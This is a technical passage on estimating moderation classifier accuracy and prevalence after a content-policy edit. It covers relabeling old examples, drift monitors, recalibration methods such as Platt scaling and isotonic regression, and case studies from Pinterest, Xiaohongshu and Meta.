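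The result also applies when nobody has edited the policy. Garg and colleagues point out that the same new traffic can fit either a base-rate shift or a traffic shift, with different error rates. After the doubling of severe content, for example, the classifier's error rate comes out at about 2.0% if the operator assumes a base-rate shift, but 2.6% if the operator assumes that each score band kept its meaning. No method that uses only this data can be right in both cases, and that includes the confidence-based accuracy estimate that Garg and colleagues propose.

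A promise about one class, such as catching at least 90% of violations, has the same problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that old labels and new traffic do not determine how the items in a class score after the shift. A method can still keep such a promise by preparing for the worst case, but it may have to flag almost everything. Suppose the platform knew only that the new policy bans severe content and some unknown 3% of the remaining traffic. There would be 4,000 violations in every 100,000 items, and the platform could miss at most 400 of them. Since any unflagged item might be one of the newly banned ones, it could leave only 400 items unflagged and would have to flag the other 99.6%.

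### Moving the cut-off for a positive review

González and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles an edit to a severity cut-off. They again used Amazon reviews, now with equal numbers of each star rating, and varied how many stars a review needed to count as positive. Their four cut-offs ranged from anything above one star to five stars only. As before, they trained on 5,000 reviews and tested on samples of 500, but the training and test sets could have different cut-offs. The mix of reviews stayed the same throughout, so only the rule changed.

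They tried six methods on 8,000 samples each, including naive counting, the adjusted count and the Saerens method. The error of all six grew as the two cut-offs moved apart. The methods overestimated the share of positive reviews when the new cut-off was stricter than the old one and underestimated it when the new cut-off was looser. These results match the general argument. Each step in the cut-off changes the true share by 20 percentage points, so a method that measured the share under the old rule perfectly would be wrong by 20 points after one step and 60 after three.

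González and colleagues also warn that a changed rule can make a poor method look good. In a second experiment, they fixed the share of positive reviews at 50% in the training data and 75% in the test samples. When both used the same cut-off for a positive review, averaging the classifier's scores gave an estimate about 15 points from the true share, because this method tends to underestimate such an increase. If the test cut-off becomes stricter, so that three-star reviews no longer count as positive, the classifier still tends to score them as positive. This raises the estimate and cancels part of the error. They say that the improvement is accidental and should not be credited to the method.

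The same thing happens on the invented platform. Naive counting puts the base rate at 2.76%, which is 1.76 points too high before the edit and 1.24 points too low afterward. The adjusted count is exactly right before the edit and 3 points too low afterward. If the operator compared the two methods on a freshly labeled sample just after the edit, naive counting would look better, but only because this edit happened to reclassify 3% of traffic. An edit that reclassified 1.76% would have made naive counting exactly right until the next edit.

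### Monitors that see only the traffic

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million consumer loans made between 2008 and 2018, each labeled by whether the borrower defaulted. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans scored the loans of each later year. Four monitors tracked the distribution of the scores, the borrowers' characteristics, the uncertainty of the predictions and the distribution of the model's confidence. Solozobov then changed only the labels of some loans, flipping 3% in 2009 and rising to 25% from 2013 onward. Flipping the labels did not change any of the four measurements in any of the ten years.

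In another version, Solozobov added random noise to income and two other features. The monitors reacted to the noise, but no reading changed further when Solozobov also flipped the labels of up to 20% of loans.

These results were certain in advance because the monitors don't use labels. Solozobov presents them as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitoring code. The monitors' behavior on the unaltered loans is more informative. Lending standards and borrowers changed so much over the decade that three of the four monitors had gone off by 2011, and all four went off every year from 2012. This was an unusually severe test because Solozobov never retrained the 2008 model. Even so, an operator relying on these monitors would have received yearly alarms about changes in the traffic but no additional warning when a quarter of the labels changed.

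Label-free detectors usually rely on the assumption, described in *Time to Retrain?* (2024), that the traffic and the rule often change at the same time. This can be reasonable when both changes have a common cause, such as a new kind of fraud that brings unfamiliar transactions. It is a poor assumption on the day of a policy edit. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), who developed a detector at American Express, accept the same limit in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. Without labels, they can detect a rule change only if the traffic changes too.

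*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) uses hate speech in live tweets as an example of a task where labels are hard to get. Its method tracks the rule indirectly, using where items fall relative to the classifier's decision boundary. This can show that more items have become hard to classify, but on the day the rule changes, just as many items lie near the boundary as before.

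*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) explains that most established drift detectors track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it gets significantly worse, which requires labels. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) includes a method that measures the size of a rule change directly, but it also requires labels for items from after the change, because it pairs old items with new ones and compares their labels.

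A label-free detector may raise an alarm a few weeks after a policy edit, once people start to adapt. Suppose borderline posts fall by half, from 3% of traffic to 1.5%, and benign posts take their place. The flag rate drops to 2.33%, and an adjusted count with the old error rates gives 0.5%. The operator would conclude that violations have halved from 1% of traffic, when under the new policy they have fallen from 4% to 2.5%. The detector has detected the reaction to the edit, but the estimate still relies on the old policy's definition of a violation.

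### Assuming that only a few features change

The impossibility result doesn't rule out methods that assume more about the shift, but the two standard assumptions don't help here. Assuming a traffic shift means assuming that the rule hasn't changed. Assuming a base-rate shift rules out a change in the base rate while the traffic stays the same, which is why the adjusted count was 1%.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes a more flexible assumption, sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may change together, but among items with the same label and the same values for those features, the distribution of the other features must stay the same (P(other features | changed features, label) is fixed).

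In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, departures have risen in some states and fallen in others, but within each state, the customers who leave resemble those who left before. In moderation, threats might become more common in one language and rarer in another, while the threats in each language still read like earlier ones. A correction that assumed one base rate for all languages would be wrong for both.

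Chen and colleagues' algorithm weights old labeled examples to match the new traffic, with weights that may depend only on the label and a few features. It then uses the weighted examples to estimate how well the classifier performs on the new traffic. On datasets with natural shifts, its estimates had up to 66% less error than those of standard methods. The answer is unique only if the unchanged features differ enough between classes, and this condition fails if more than half the features are allowed to change.

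An operator could use this method when violations grow unevenly across languages or regions, but not to measure the effect of a policy edit on unchanged traffic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when traffic is identical, the method estimates no change in performance, even though the true change could be anything. Tasche (2023) proves a stronger result in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*. If the features outside the changed set carry enough information about the label, then unchanged traffic and sparse joint shift together imply that P(Y|X) is unchanged too, so the assumption of sparse joint shift excludes a pure rule change.

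Tasche gives an example of a change that the assumption excludes, in which every item's probability of belonging to one class is squared, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. The features can keep the same distribution, but under the same condition no sparse joint shift can produce the new labels. Tasche's theory also requires that anything impossible before the shift remains impossible afterward. A new ban violates this requirement too, because no borderline post could break the rules under a policy that allowed all borderline posts.

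### What the text of the edit adds

In the general theory, the new rule can be anything and can take effect at any time. An operator, however, has the written rule and its effective date. With the date, the operator doesn't need to detect the change and can separate labels made under the old policy from those made under the new one. The text of the rule limits which items' labels can have changed, which bounds the error rates.

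Suppose the new policy still bans everything the old one did, and the operator knows that it also bans another 3% of traffic. Every 100,000 items now contain 4,000 violations, 1,000 old and 3,000 new. The classifier flags 900 of the old ones. It also flags 1,860 items that the old policy allowed, but the operator doesn't know how many of these are newly banned. If none are, recall is 900 out of 4,000, or 22.5%. If all of them are, it is 2,760 out of 4,000, or 69%. The true recall is 45%, near the middle of that range.

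More generally, let r be the reclassified share of traffic and m the part of it that the classifier flags, both in percentage points. Then

recall = (0.9 + m) / (1 + r)

where m lies between zero and the smaller of r and 1.86. The bounds depend strongly on r:

| Reclassified share of traffic | New base rate | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 60% | 93% |
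| 1% | 2% | 45% | 95% |
| 3% | 4% | 22.5% | 69% |
| 6% | 7% | 13% | 39% |

These ranges are wide but still useful. If the edit reclassifies more than about 2.1% of traffic, recall must have fallen below 90%, whatever scores the classifier gives the newly banned items. After a smaller edit, recall may have risen, because the new ban might cover exactly the items that the classifier used to flag by mistake. The share of flagged items that violate the policy cannot fall if the edit only widens the ban. If 3% of traffic is reclassified, that share is between 32.6% and 100%.

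A policy text doesn't include the share of traffic it reclassifies, but the operator may find that figure in old records, for instance if reviewers tagged borderline content while it was still allowed. A rough guess is much less useful, because if the operator knows only that the share is between 2% and 4%, recall could be anywhere from 18% to 92%.

The bounds are much tighter when an edit only permits content that used to be banned. Suppose a new exemption covers 0.3% of traffic, leaving 700 violations in every 100,000 items. The classifier missed only 100 of the original 1,000, so it misses at most 100 of the 700, and recall is between 86% and 100%. The share of flagged items that violate the policy falls from 32.6% to between 21.7% and 25.4%. A wider ban leaves much more uncertainty because the newly banned items could be among the 97,140 allowed items that the classifier doesn't flag.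 If one edit adds both the 3% ban and the 0.3% exemption, recall could be anywhere from 16% to 69%.

If a clearer text also leads reviewers to judge old categories differently, the true recall may lie outside all these bounds.

Plausible assumptions about the newly banned content don't narrow the range much. For example, it seems safe to assume that borderline posts are at least as likely to score high as the average post the old policy allowed. But the classifier flagged only 1.88% of allowed posts, so this assumption guarantees just 56 more detected violations and raises the lower bound from 22.5% to 23.9%.

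To replace the range with a single figure, the operator needs to know how many of the 1,860 flagged items that the old policy allowed are now violations. The operator can find this out only by having a person or system apply the new text to those items. Because the edit left the traffic unchanged, posts from the week before it took effect work as well as new ones.

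## Relabeling old examples under the new policy

Most operators already have content that reviewers labeled under the old policy. If reviewers relabel the same items under the new policy, the operator can see which labels change and in which direction. Relabeling can start once the new policy is written, before it takes effect.

### The old-to-new label table

Relabeling 100,000 randomly chosen posts on the invented platform would give this table:

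| | Allowed under the new policy | Violating under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed under the old policy | 96,000 | 3,000 |
| Violating under the old policy | 0 | 1,000 |

The 3,000 posts in the top right are newly banned. A new exemption would put posts in the bottom left, which is empty here because the edit only widens the ban. The base rate rises by the difference between these two cells, and their sum is the number of posts whose label changed.

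The operator can also use the classifier's stored scores to count how many of the 1,860 flagged posts allowed under the old policy violate the new one. The count is 900, which puts recall at 45% instead of somewhere between 22.5% and 69%.

A much smaller sample is enough for a useful estimate. A random sample of 2,000 posts would include about 60 newly banned ones, which gives a reclassified share of 3% with a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. Reviewers can reduce that error by skipping old violations, which a wider ban leaves unchanged, and by reading more posts from the score bands where labels often change. If they read 200 previously allowed posts from the high band, 300 from the medium band and 1,500 from the low band, the standard error falls to 0.25 points. A random sample would need nearly 5,000 posts to match that. Most of the remaining error comes from the low band, which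 holds 92% of traffic, though only about one in 150 of its posts is newly banned.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so some labels change for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a second reading under the same policy text changed the label of 1% of benign posts, 960 of every 100,000 posts would wrongly appear to be newly banned, almost a third as many as really are. An edit that reclassified 0.3% of traffic would be indistinguishable from this noise. The operator can measure the noise by having reviewers also reread part of the sample under the old policy.

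Such inconsistency is probably worst near the boundary of a rule. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labeled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a subset of safe posts but disagreed on 163 in a subset of moderated ones, mostly over rude, intolerant or threatening content. They refined their guidelines after discussing the first batch, so even a new labeling project can involve a small policy edit.

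### Experts relabel the gold set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* describes a procedure for policy updates. Subject-matter experts label and adjudicate the items in Pinterest's gold set, and the company links each label to a fixed version of the policy. When the policy changes, the experts relabel the set and keep both labels for each item. A Sankey diagram then shows policy and product teams how many items moved from each old label to each new one.

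Pinterest next scores every reviewer against the new labels only, whether the reviewer is a single non-expert, a panel of three, or a language model with a given prompt. On adult content, a majority vote of three people had a recall 4.0 points higher than one person's and a false positive rate 2.8 points lower. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, had a recall 22.5 points higher, but its false positive rate was also 47.7 points higher. Repeating this comparison after each edit shows which reviewers have adapted.

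Pinterest also measures how well reviewers agree with one another, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance matters when violations are rare. Two people who each flag a random 1% of posts agree 98% of the time, but their kappa is zero. Low agreement suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training was ineffective. If labelers agree with each other but make many errors on the gold set, that suggests they share a misunderstanding. After a policy change, the most likely one is that they are all still applying the old rule.

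An overall score against the new labels can miss a decline on rules that have not changed, although the Pinterest paper argues that it is enough to detect one. Suppose an edit reclassifies 200 items in a gold set of 1,000. A reviewer who applies the old policy perfectly scores 80% against the new labels. After retraining, the reviewer gets 180 of the 200 reclassified items right but makes 80 new mistakes on the other 800, where the rules have not changed. The overall score still rises to 90%. Since Pinterest keeps both sets of labels, it could score the reclassified items separately from the rest.

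### Recomputing labels from recorded facts

Having experts relabel examples takes up their time after every policy edit. It takes less work to record facts about each item once and write the policy as a rule over those facts. If reviewers on the invented platform had tagged every post as severe, borderline or benign, the old rule would be "block if severe" and the new one "block if severe or borderline". A computer could then relabel the whole archive in seconds.

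*PolicyShiftGuard* uses this method to build PolicyShiftBench, a set of images with labels under 28 different policies. Three AI models answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each of 8,973 images, such as whether it shows a real weapon or has a medical purpose. The models did not judge whether an image broke a policy. A majority vote settled each answer, and a program applied the rules. Two of the rules for nudity include these clauses:

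- Social media: block exposed genitals or female nipples unless the context is artistic, cultural or sporting.
- Medical reference: block them unless the context is medical or educational.

Replacing the social media rule with the medical one would newly ban a nude oil painting and permit an anatomical photograph. The program can list every image that becomes banned or permitted, and an auditor can trace each change to a particular clause.

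Turning a policy into a rule also exposes ambiguities in the policy's text. The social media policy's written description allows medical and educational content, but the program's rule has no medical exemption for exposed genitals. A person relabeling from the description could reasonably allow an anatomical photograph that the program blocks.

All three models agreed on 97.5% of the 475,569 answers. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because most images probably lack most of the 53 attributes, and the models could share the same mistakes. The human audit is more informative. When auditors saw the image and the policy but not the benchmark's label, their decisions matched the label 88% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 90% on the other. When they could see the label, they judged 95% of the examples to be sound, though seeing it may have made them more likely to accept it. An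 error rate of around 5% is tolerable in a benchmark where half the labels are violations, but it is too high for estimating a base rate of 1%.

The method fails when the new rule depends on a fact that nobody recorded. PolicyShiftBench has a single attribute for real modern weapons, which covers firearms, grenades and tanks, so a rule based on its attributes can't ban firearms while permitting tanks. The attributes also don't distinguish a 29-round magazine from a 30-round one, a distinction YouTube's advertising rules made until February 2026.

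This failure can be hard to notice. The PolicyShiftBench program treats an attribute with no settled value as false. This never happened in the published data, but if an operator treated unrecorded attributes the same way, the program would run without an error message, and a new ban or exemption based on those attributes would appear to have no effect. Someone has to go back and record the missing attributes, although the old ones can reduce the work. For a rule about firearms, only images already marked as showing weapons need to be reviewed again.

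### Relabeled precedents as a classifier

In some systems, relabeling the stored examples changes moderation decisions directly. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe one such system, CaseLaw, from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. It decides each new post by comparing it with precedents:

1. A model called NoteCap summarizes the post in a fixed format, with a few fragments quoted from the post, its main claim, its topic and its style of expression.
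2. An encoder turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 precedents.
4. Each precedent counts as one vote for its current label if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity differs between precedents and is higher for those whose risk is only implicit.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no precedent is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

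Neither model changes when the policy does. Instead, moderators search the library using keywords and examples of posts that the new rule covers, and relabel the affected precedents. The next similar post then gets a different decision.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. The new policy added four exemptions, including one for expressions of sadness about a relationship and one for factual accounts of an individual that don't generalize to a whole gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged over the four levels. Class-RAG, the strongest competitor, is a trained classifier that takes the policy and similar examples from an editable library as input.

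| Method | Precision / recall, old policy | Precision / recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Language model with a fixed example library | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while each of the others lost more than ten. The model with the fixed library was bound to lose points because its examples kept their old labels.

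CaseLaw doesn't need retraining after a policy edit, but moderators do need to relabel the affected precedents. The edit affected a fifth of all posts, which would be about 8,000 of the 40,000 precedents. In the experiment, moderators had already checked every post for the exemptions, so the results don't show what happens when a search misses some of the affected cases. A new post will generally get the new label only if moderators have relabeled most of the precedents that vote on it. All four exemptions lower a post's risk level. A ban on content that used to seem harmless would be a harder test, partly because NoteCap selects fragments for their apparent risk and may leave out the newly relevant ones.

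The size and balance of the precedent library also affect performance. With 1,000 precedents, the average F1 score under the same evaluation fell from 83.8% to 64.0%. It fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many precedents as the rarest, and the lowest recall for any label dropped from 76.6% to 51.4%. A policy edit that moves thousands of cases from one label to another can create this kind of imbalance, so moderators may have to add precedents as well as relabel them.

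### What an old gold set leaves out

Reviewers usually build a gold set to test an existing policy, so it may contain few examples of content that was uncontroversial at the time. It is also rarely a random sample, so percentages measured on it usually don't apply to traffic. Pinterest's set for adult content, for example, has similar numbers of positive and negative examples, and the company deliberately oversamples rare content and edge cases.

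Suppose the invented platform has a gold set of 500 severe posts and 500 allowed ones. The results after the edit depend on how the experts chose the allowed posts:

| Choice of the 500 allowed posts | Borderline posts among them | Share of gold set reclassified | Recall on gold set, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from allowed traffic | 15 | 1.5% | 88% |
| With extra borderline cases | 200 | 20% | 73% |

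In real traffic, the edit reclassifies 3% of posts and recall is 45%. The gold sets overstate recall because severe posts, which the classifier catches easily, make up most of their violations but only a quarter of violations in traffic. The operator can correct this by weighting each group by its share of traffic:

recall = (1% × 0.90 + 3% × 0.30) / 4% = 45%

The correction works on average for both sets, but the standard error of the recall estimate is about 9 points for the set with 15 borderline posts and 2.4 points for the set with 200. The experts therefore help by collecting hard cases, as long as they record how they chose them. The operator still needs a random sample of traffic to learn that 3% of it is borderline.

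Weighting can't help if the gold set has no examples of the newly banned content. For instance, a set from before YouTube's 2025 ban on false claims that nicotine is harmless might contain no such videos. Pinterest tries to reduce this risk by looking for gaps in advance. It sorts images into 256 clusters by appearance and meaning, and counts how many of them the gold set includes. A separate model estimates how likely each candidate image is to belong to the gold set, and experts label the least likely ones next. But one image is enough to count a cluster as covered, and a new rule may ban some images in a cluster and allow others. Once a policy edit is written, a targeted search like the one Lu and colleagues describe is a more direct way to find missing examples.

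### Linking a published series across an edit

Several platforms publish prevalence figures, and a policy edit breaks the series because the figures before and after it count different things. Suppose the invented platform reports 1.0% in the last quarter under the old policy and 4.4% in the first quarter under the new one. If reviewers label both quarters' samples under both policies, they can separate the causes:

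| Sample | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter before the edit | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| First quarter after the edit | 1.2% | 4.4% |

The rule change added 3.0 points, and the change in traffic added 0.4. Severe content grew by a fifth, which the published figures alone would not have shown. The ratio between the figures under the two policies fell from 4.0 to 3.7, so multiplying every older figure by four would only approximate the series.

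Labeling the same posts twice is also more precise than comparing two separate samples. If the base rate is near 4% and an edit reclassifies 0.1% of traffic, a sample of 10,000 posts labeled twice measures the effect with a standard error of 0.03 points. With two separate samples of 10,000, the standard error would be 0.28 points, nearly three times the effect.

Meta's January 2025 rule change shows what is lost without such a comparison. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that the company rewrote its hate speech section and explicitly permitted some statements, including allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta also changed its enforcement. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it raised the thresholds of automated systems, turned some systems off, and relied more on user reports for less severe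 violations.

The published figures show that Meta removed less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the company acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook that quarter, the fewest since 2018. But that count doesn't show how much of the drop came from a narrower rule rather than from higher thresholds and less searching.

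Meta also reported that prevalence was largely unchanged for most types of violation. Permitting previously banned content lowers measured prevalence, while weaker enforcement tends to raise it, so the figure for hateful content could stay steady even if users saw more of it. The digital-rights group SMEX warns that the new definitions make the quarter hard to compare with earlier ones. Meta's statement that it halved enforcement mistakes in the United States also depends on the rules in force, since removing a post is a mistake only if the policy allows that post.

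Labeling samples under both the old and new rules would have answered some of these questions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that the company estimates prevalence by labeling samples of content. If reviewers had also labeled the December 2024 sample under the January rules, Meta could have said how much hateful content the edit reclassified. By continuing to apply the old rules to later samples, it could have shown whether people saw more of the content those rules banned.

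A series can also break when reviewers start to apply the same rule differently. Meta's 2024 report attributes a rise in measured violent content to better training for the people who label samples. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), improved measurement raised the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram although views of it had not increased. With later figures from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the series for violent and graphic content on Facebook runs as follows:

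| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and work to reduce enforcement mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | higher | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affect labels |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
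| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The published figure roughly tripled in eighteen months, but part of the rise came from changes in labeling, and Meta's summaries don't show how much. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, which may have made the new figures hard to compare with the old ones. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta could have shown how much of the fall came from the new way of measuring if both the old reviewers and the new tools had labeled the same sample.

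## Moving thresholds and refitting scores

Once reviewers have labeled some content under the new policy, the operator can adapt the old classifier without retraining it. The simplest change is to move the threshold. The operator can also refit the scores, so that a score of 0.50 again means a 50% chance of a violation. Both methods take few resources, but they work well only if the classifier already gives newly banned content higher scores than allowed content.

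### Lowering the threshold

After the edit on the invented platform, flagging only high scores catches 45% of violations. If the platform also flags medium scores, it flags 8,180 of every 100,000 posts instead of 2,760, and 3,380 of the flagged posts are violations. Recall rises to 84.5%, while precision falls from 65.2% to 41.3%.

The lower threshold catches 1,580 more violations and wrongly flags 3,840 more allowed posts, so it is worthwhile if missing a violation is at least 2.4 times as bad as flagging an allowed post. This tradeoff is hard to see from the F1 score, which rises only from 53% to 56% even though the platform now flags three times as much content.

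The result is much worse if the classifier scores the newly banned 3% the same as benign content, as it might with a category it never saw in training. Flagging high and medium scores would then catch only 28% of violations, with a precision of 19%. Adding the medium band would flag another 200 violations and 3,840 allowed posts, which would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 19 times as bad as a wrong flag. To reach 90% recall, the platform would have to flag about 87% of all traffic.

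### Three ways to refit scores

The standard methods for refitting scores are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. The first two, described earlier as fixes for overconfident scores, work on log-odds, the logarithm of s/(1 − s) for a score s.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T, and a T above 1 makes scores less extreme. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b. The operator chooses T, or a and b, to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With a fixed at 1, Platt scaling has the same form as the base-rate correction, which adds the same constant to every item's log-odds.

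Isotonic regression finds the step function that best fits the labels without ever decreasing as the score rises, and it assumes no fixed formula for the curve. The usual algorithm, which *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) describes, sorts the labeled items by score and treats each as its own step. Whenever a step has a smaller share of violations than the step below it, the algorithm merges the two and averages their labels, repeating until no such pair remains.

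With unlimited labels under the new policy, the three methods would turn the platform's old calibrated scores into these:

| Score band | Old score | True share violating, new policy | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.6% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 76.3% | 65.2% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 29.2% | 10.3% | 18.9% | 29.2% |
| Low | 0.02% | 0.68% | 1.3% | 0.95% | 0.68% |
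| All traffic | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.50 to the other, so the high band's predicted probability stays below 50% for any T. Platt scaling matches the overall base rate but gives the wrong probability for every band. The edit multiplied the odds of a violation by about 4 in the high band and about 30 in the other two, and no choice of a and b reproduces that pattern. Isotonic regression is exact here because the share of violations still rises from band to band. More generally, *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) shows that isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities when the classifier ranks items perfectly.

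This flexibility is a disadvantage when labels are scarce. *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) warns that isotonic regression can overfit small samples. For instance, if the five highest-scoring items in a sample all happen to be violations, isotonic regression gives them a score of 100%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares isotonic regression with a histogram, which splits the scores into bins and gives each bin its observed share of violations. The guide's histogram code requires at least ten items per bin, but isotonic regression has no such minimum. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it is more stable with few labels, even when its curve is slightly the wrong shape.

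Platt scaling can also fail if the operator applies it to the classifier's probabilities instead of their log-odds. Because violations are rare, developers often discard most of the allowed examples before training, which makes the classifier overestimate the risk. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling on these probabilities cannot fully correct the overestimate, even if the classifier fits its reduced training data perfectly. Adding a constant to the log-odds can fully correct it.

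All three methods need items labeled "violating" or "allowed" under the new policy, because old labels would calibrate the scores to the old policy. The classifier must not have been trained on these items. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* gives an extreme example, in which a classifier separates its training examples perfectly, so isotonic regression on those examples returns only zeros and ones. The labeled items should also be a random sample of traffic, or be weighted to resemble one. If half the items are violations and they are not weighted, the resulting scores will be suited to a base rate of 50%.

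### What refitting cannot separate

Temperature scaling never changes the order of items, and neither does Platt scaling if a is positive. Any threshold on the new scores therefore flags exactly the same items as some threshold on the old ones. Isotonic regression can give the same score to items that used to have different scores, but it can't reverse their order.

Suppose the platform's new policy also exempts news reports that quote threats, and that these make up 1,200 of the 1,800 violations in the high band but none in the medium band. The share of violations is then 21.7% in the high band and 29.2% in the medium band. Isotonic regression merges the two bands and gives both a score of 26.7%. A histogram could rank the medium band higher, but neither method could distinguish a quoted threat from a real one with the same original score.

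An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression replaces this curve with its convex hull, which is the original curve with straight lines bridging any dents. In the news example, merging the two bands bridges a dent, but no threshold does better than the hull.

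A well-calibrated classifier may still be unable to separate acceptable from unacceptable content. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier which gives every item the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated. On the invented platform, such a classifier would score every post at 4%, from explicit threats to holiday photos. After refitting, an operator should therefore check recall and precision as well as calibration error. If recall or precision is too low, the operator needs information that the score leaves out, such as the text itself or the classifier's internal states.

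### How many labels a threshold needs

Before lowering the threshold, the operator will want to know how much recall to expect. Suppose reviewers label a random sample of traffic under the new policy and find 200 violations, of which 169 have high or medium scores. The estimated recall is 84.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.845 ± 1.96 × √(0.845 × 0.155 / 200) = 0.845 ± 0.050

The true recall is therefore probably between 79.5% and 89.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels:

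| Labeled violations | Random posts needed at a 4% base rate | Margin for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,250 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 5,000 | ±5 points |
| 800 | 20,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 3,200 | 80,000 | ±1.3 points |

The same arithmetic applies when the operator sets a threshold on a continuous score to reach a target recall. If the operator chooses the threshold so that 90% of 200 labeled violations score above it, the true recall will probably be between 86% and 94%.

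Estimating precision takes much less reviewing because reviewers need to read only flagged posts. Reading about 370 of them would be enough to estimate the platform's precision of 41.3% to within 5 points. Reading more flagged posts does little to improve the recall estimate, because it doesn't show how many violations are in the low band.

These margins assume that the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the labels. If the operator tries many thresholds and keeps the best, the measured performance of that threshold will be somewhat too high, and a fresh sample gives a fairer estimate.

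Choosing between classifiers can take fewer labels than measuring one precisely. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models and guard models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, split roughly evenly between harmful and benign. The ranking by F1 was stable with 100 items per benchmark, while the ranking by calibration error needed about 150. Real traffic contains far fewer violations, so an operator would have to read many more random posts to get the same number of harmful examples.

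### How well guard models are calibrated

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) was an early attempt to test these corrections on guard models. It measured expected calibration error across nine models and twelve sets of prompts or responses. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4 percentage points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4. The highest averages were 28.5 for prompts and 28.0 for responses. Several models, including WildGuard, gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an error of 34.9 points.

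The study compared temperature scaling with two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the model a blank input and treats any lean toward "safe" or "unsafe" as a bias to remove. Llama Guard 2, for example, rated a blank prompt 98.9% likely to be safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 90 for every prompt. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabeled items. Both methods add a constant to the log-odds, so they can't reorder items either.

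Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for five of six models, but it raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1 points. The correction multiplied WildGuard's odds of "unsafe" by about 200. This brought its error close to zero on two sets that contained only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8 to 58.7 points on a set that was mostly safe. On responses, the method made seven of nine models worse. Batch calibration raised the average error on prompts for all six models. The study attributes this to differences in how common unsafe items were. A method without labels can't distinguish a biased model from a batch that is mostly unsafe.

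Temperature scaling improved eight of the nine models on responses, but by only 0.5 to 3.3 points. The researchers had fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other data. For the three Llama Guard models, they also tried fitting it on 100 examples from the same collection as the test items. This lowered the original Llama Guard's error on prompts from 28.6 to 19.9 points, while the XSTest temperature lowered it only to 26.0. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the XSTest temperature raised the error from 11.1 to 13.0 points, while the one from matching data lowered it to 8.6. This suggests that after a policy edit, 100 labels from current traffic may recalibrate a classifier better than several hundred from an old benchmark.

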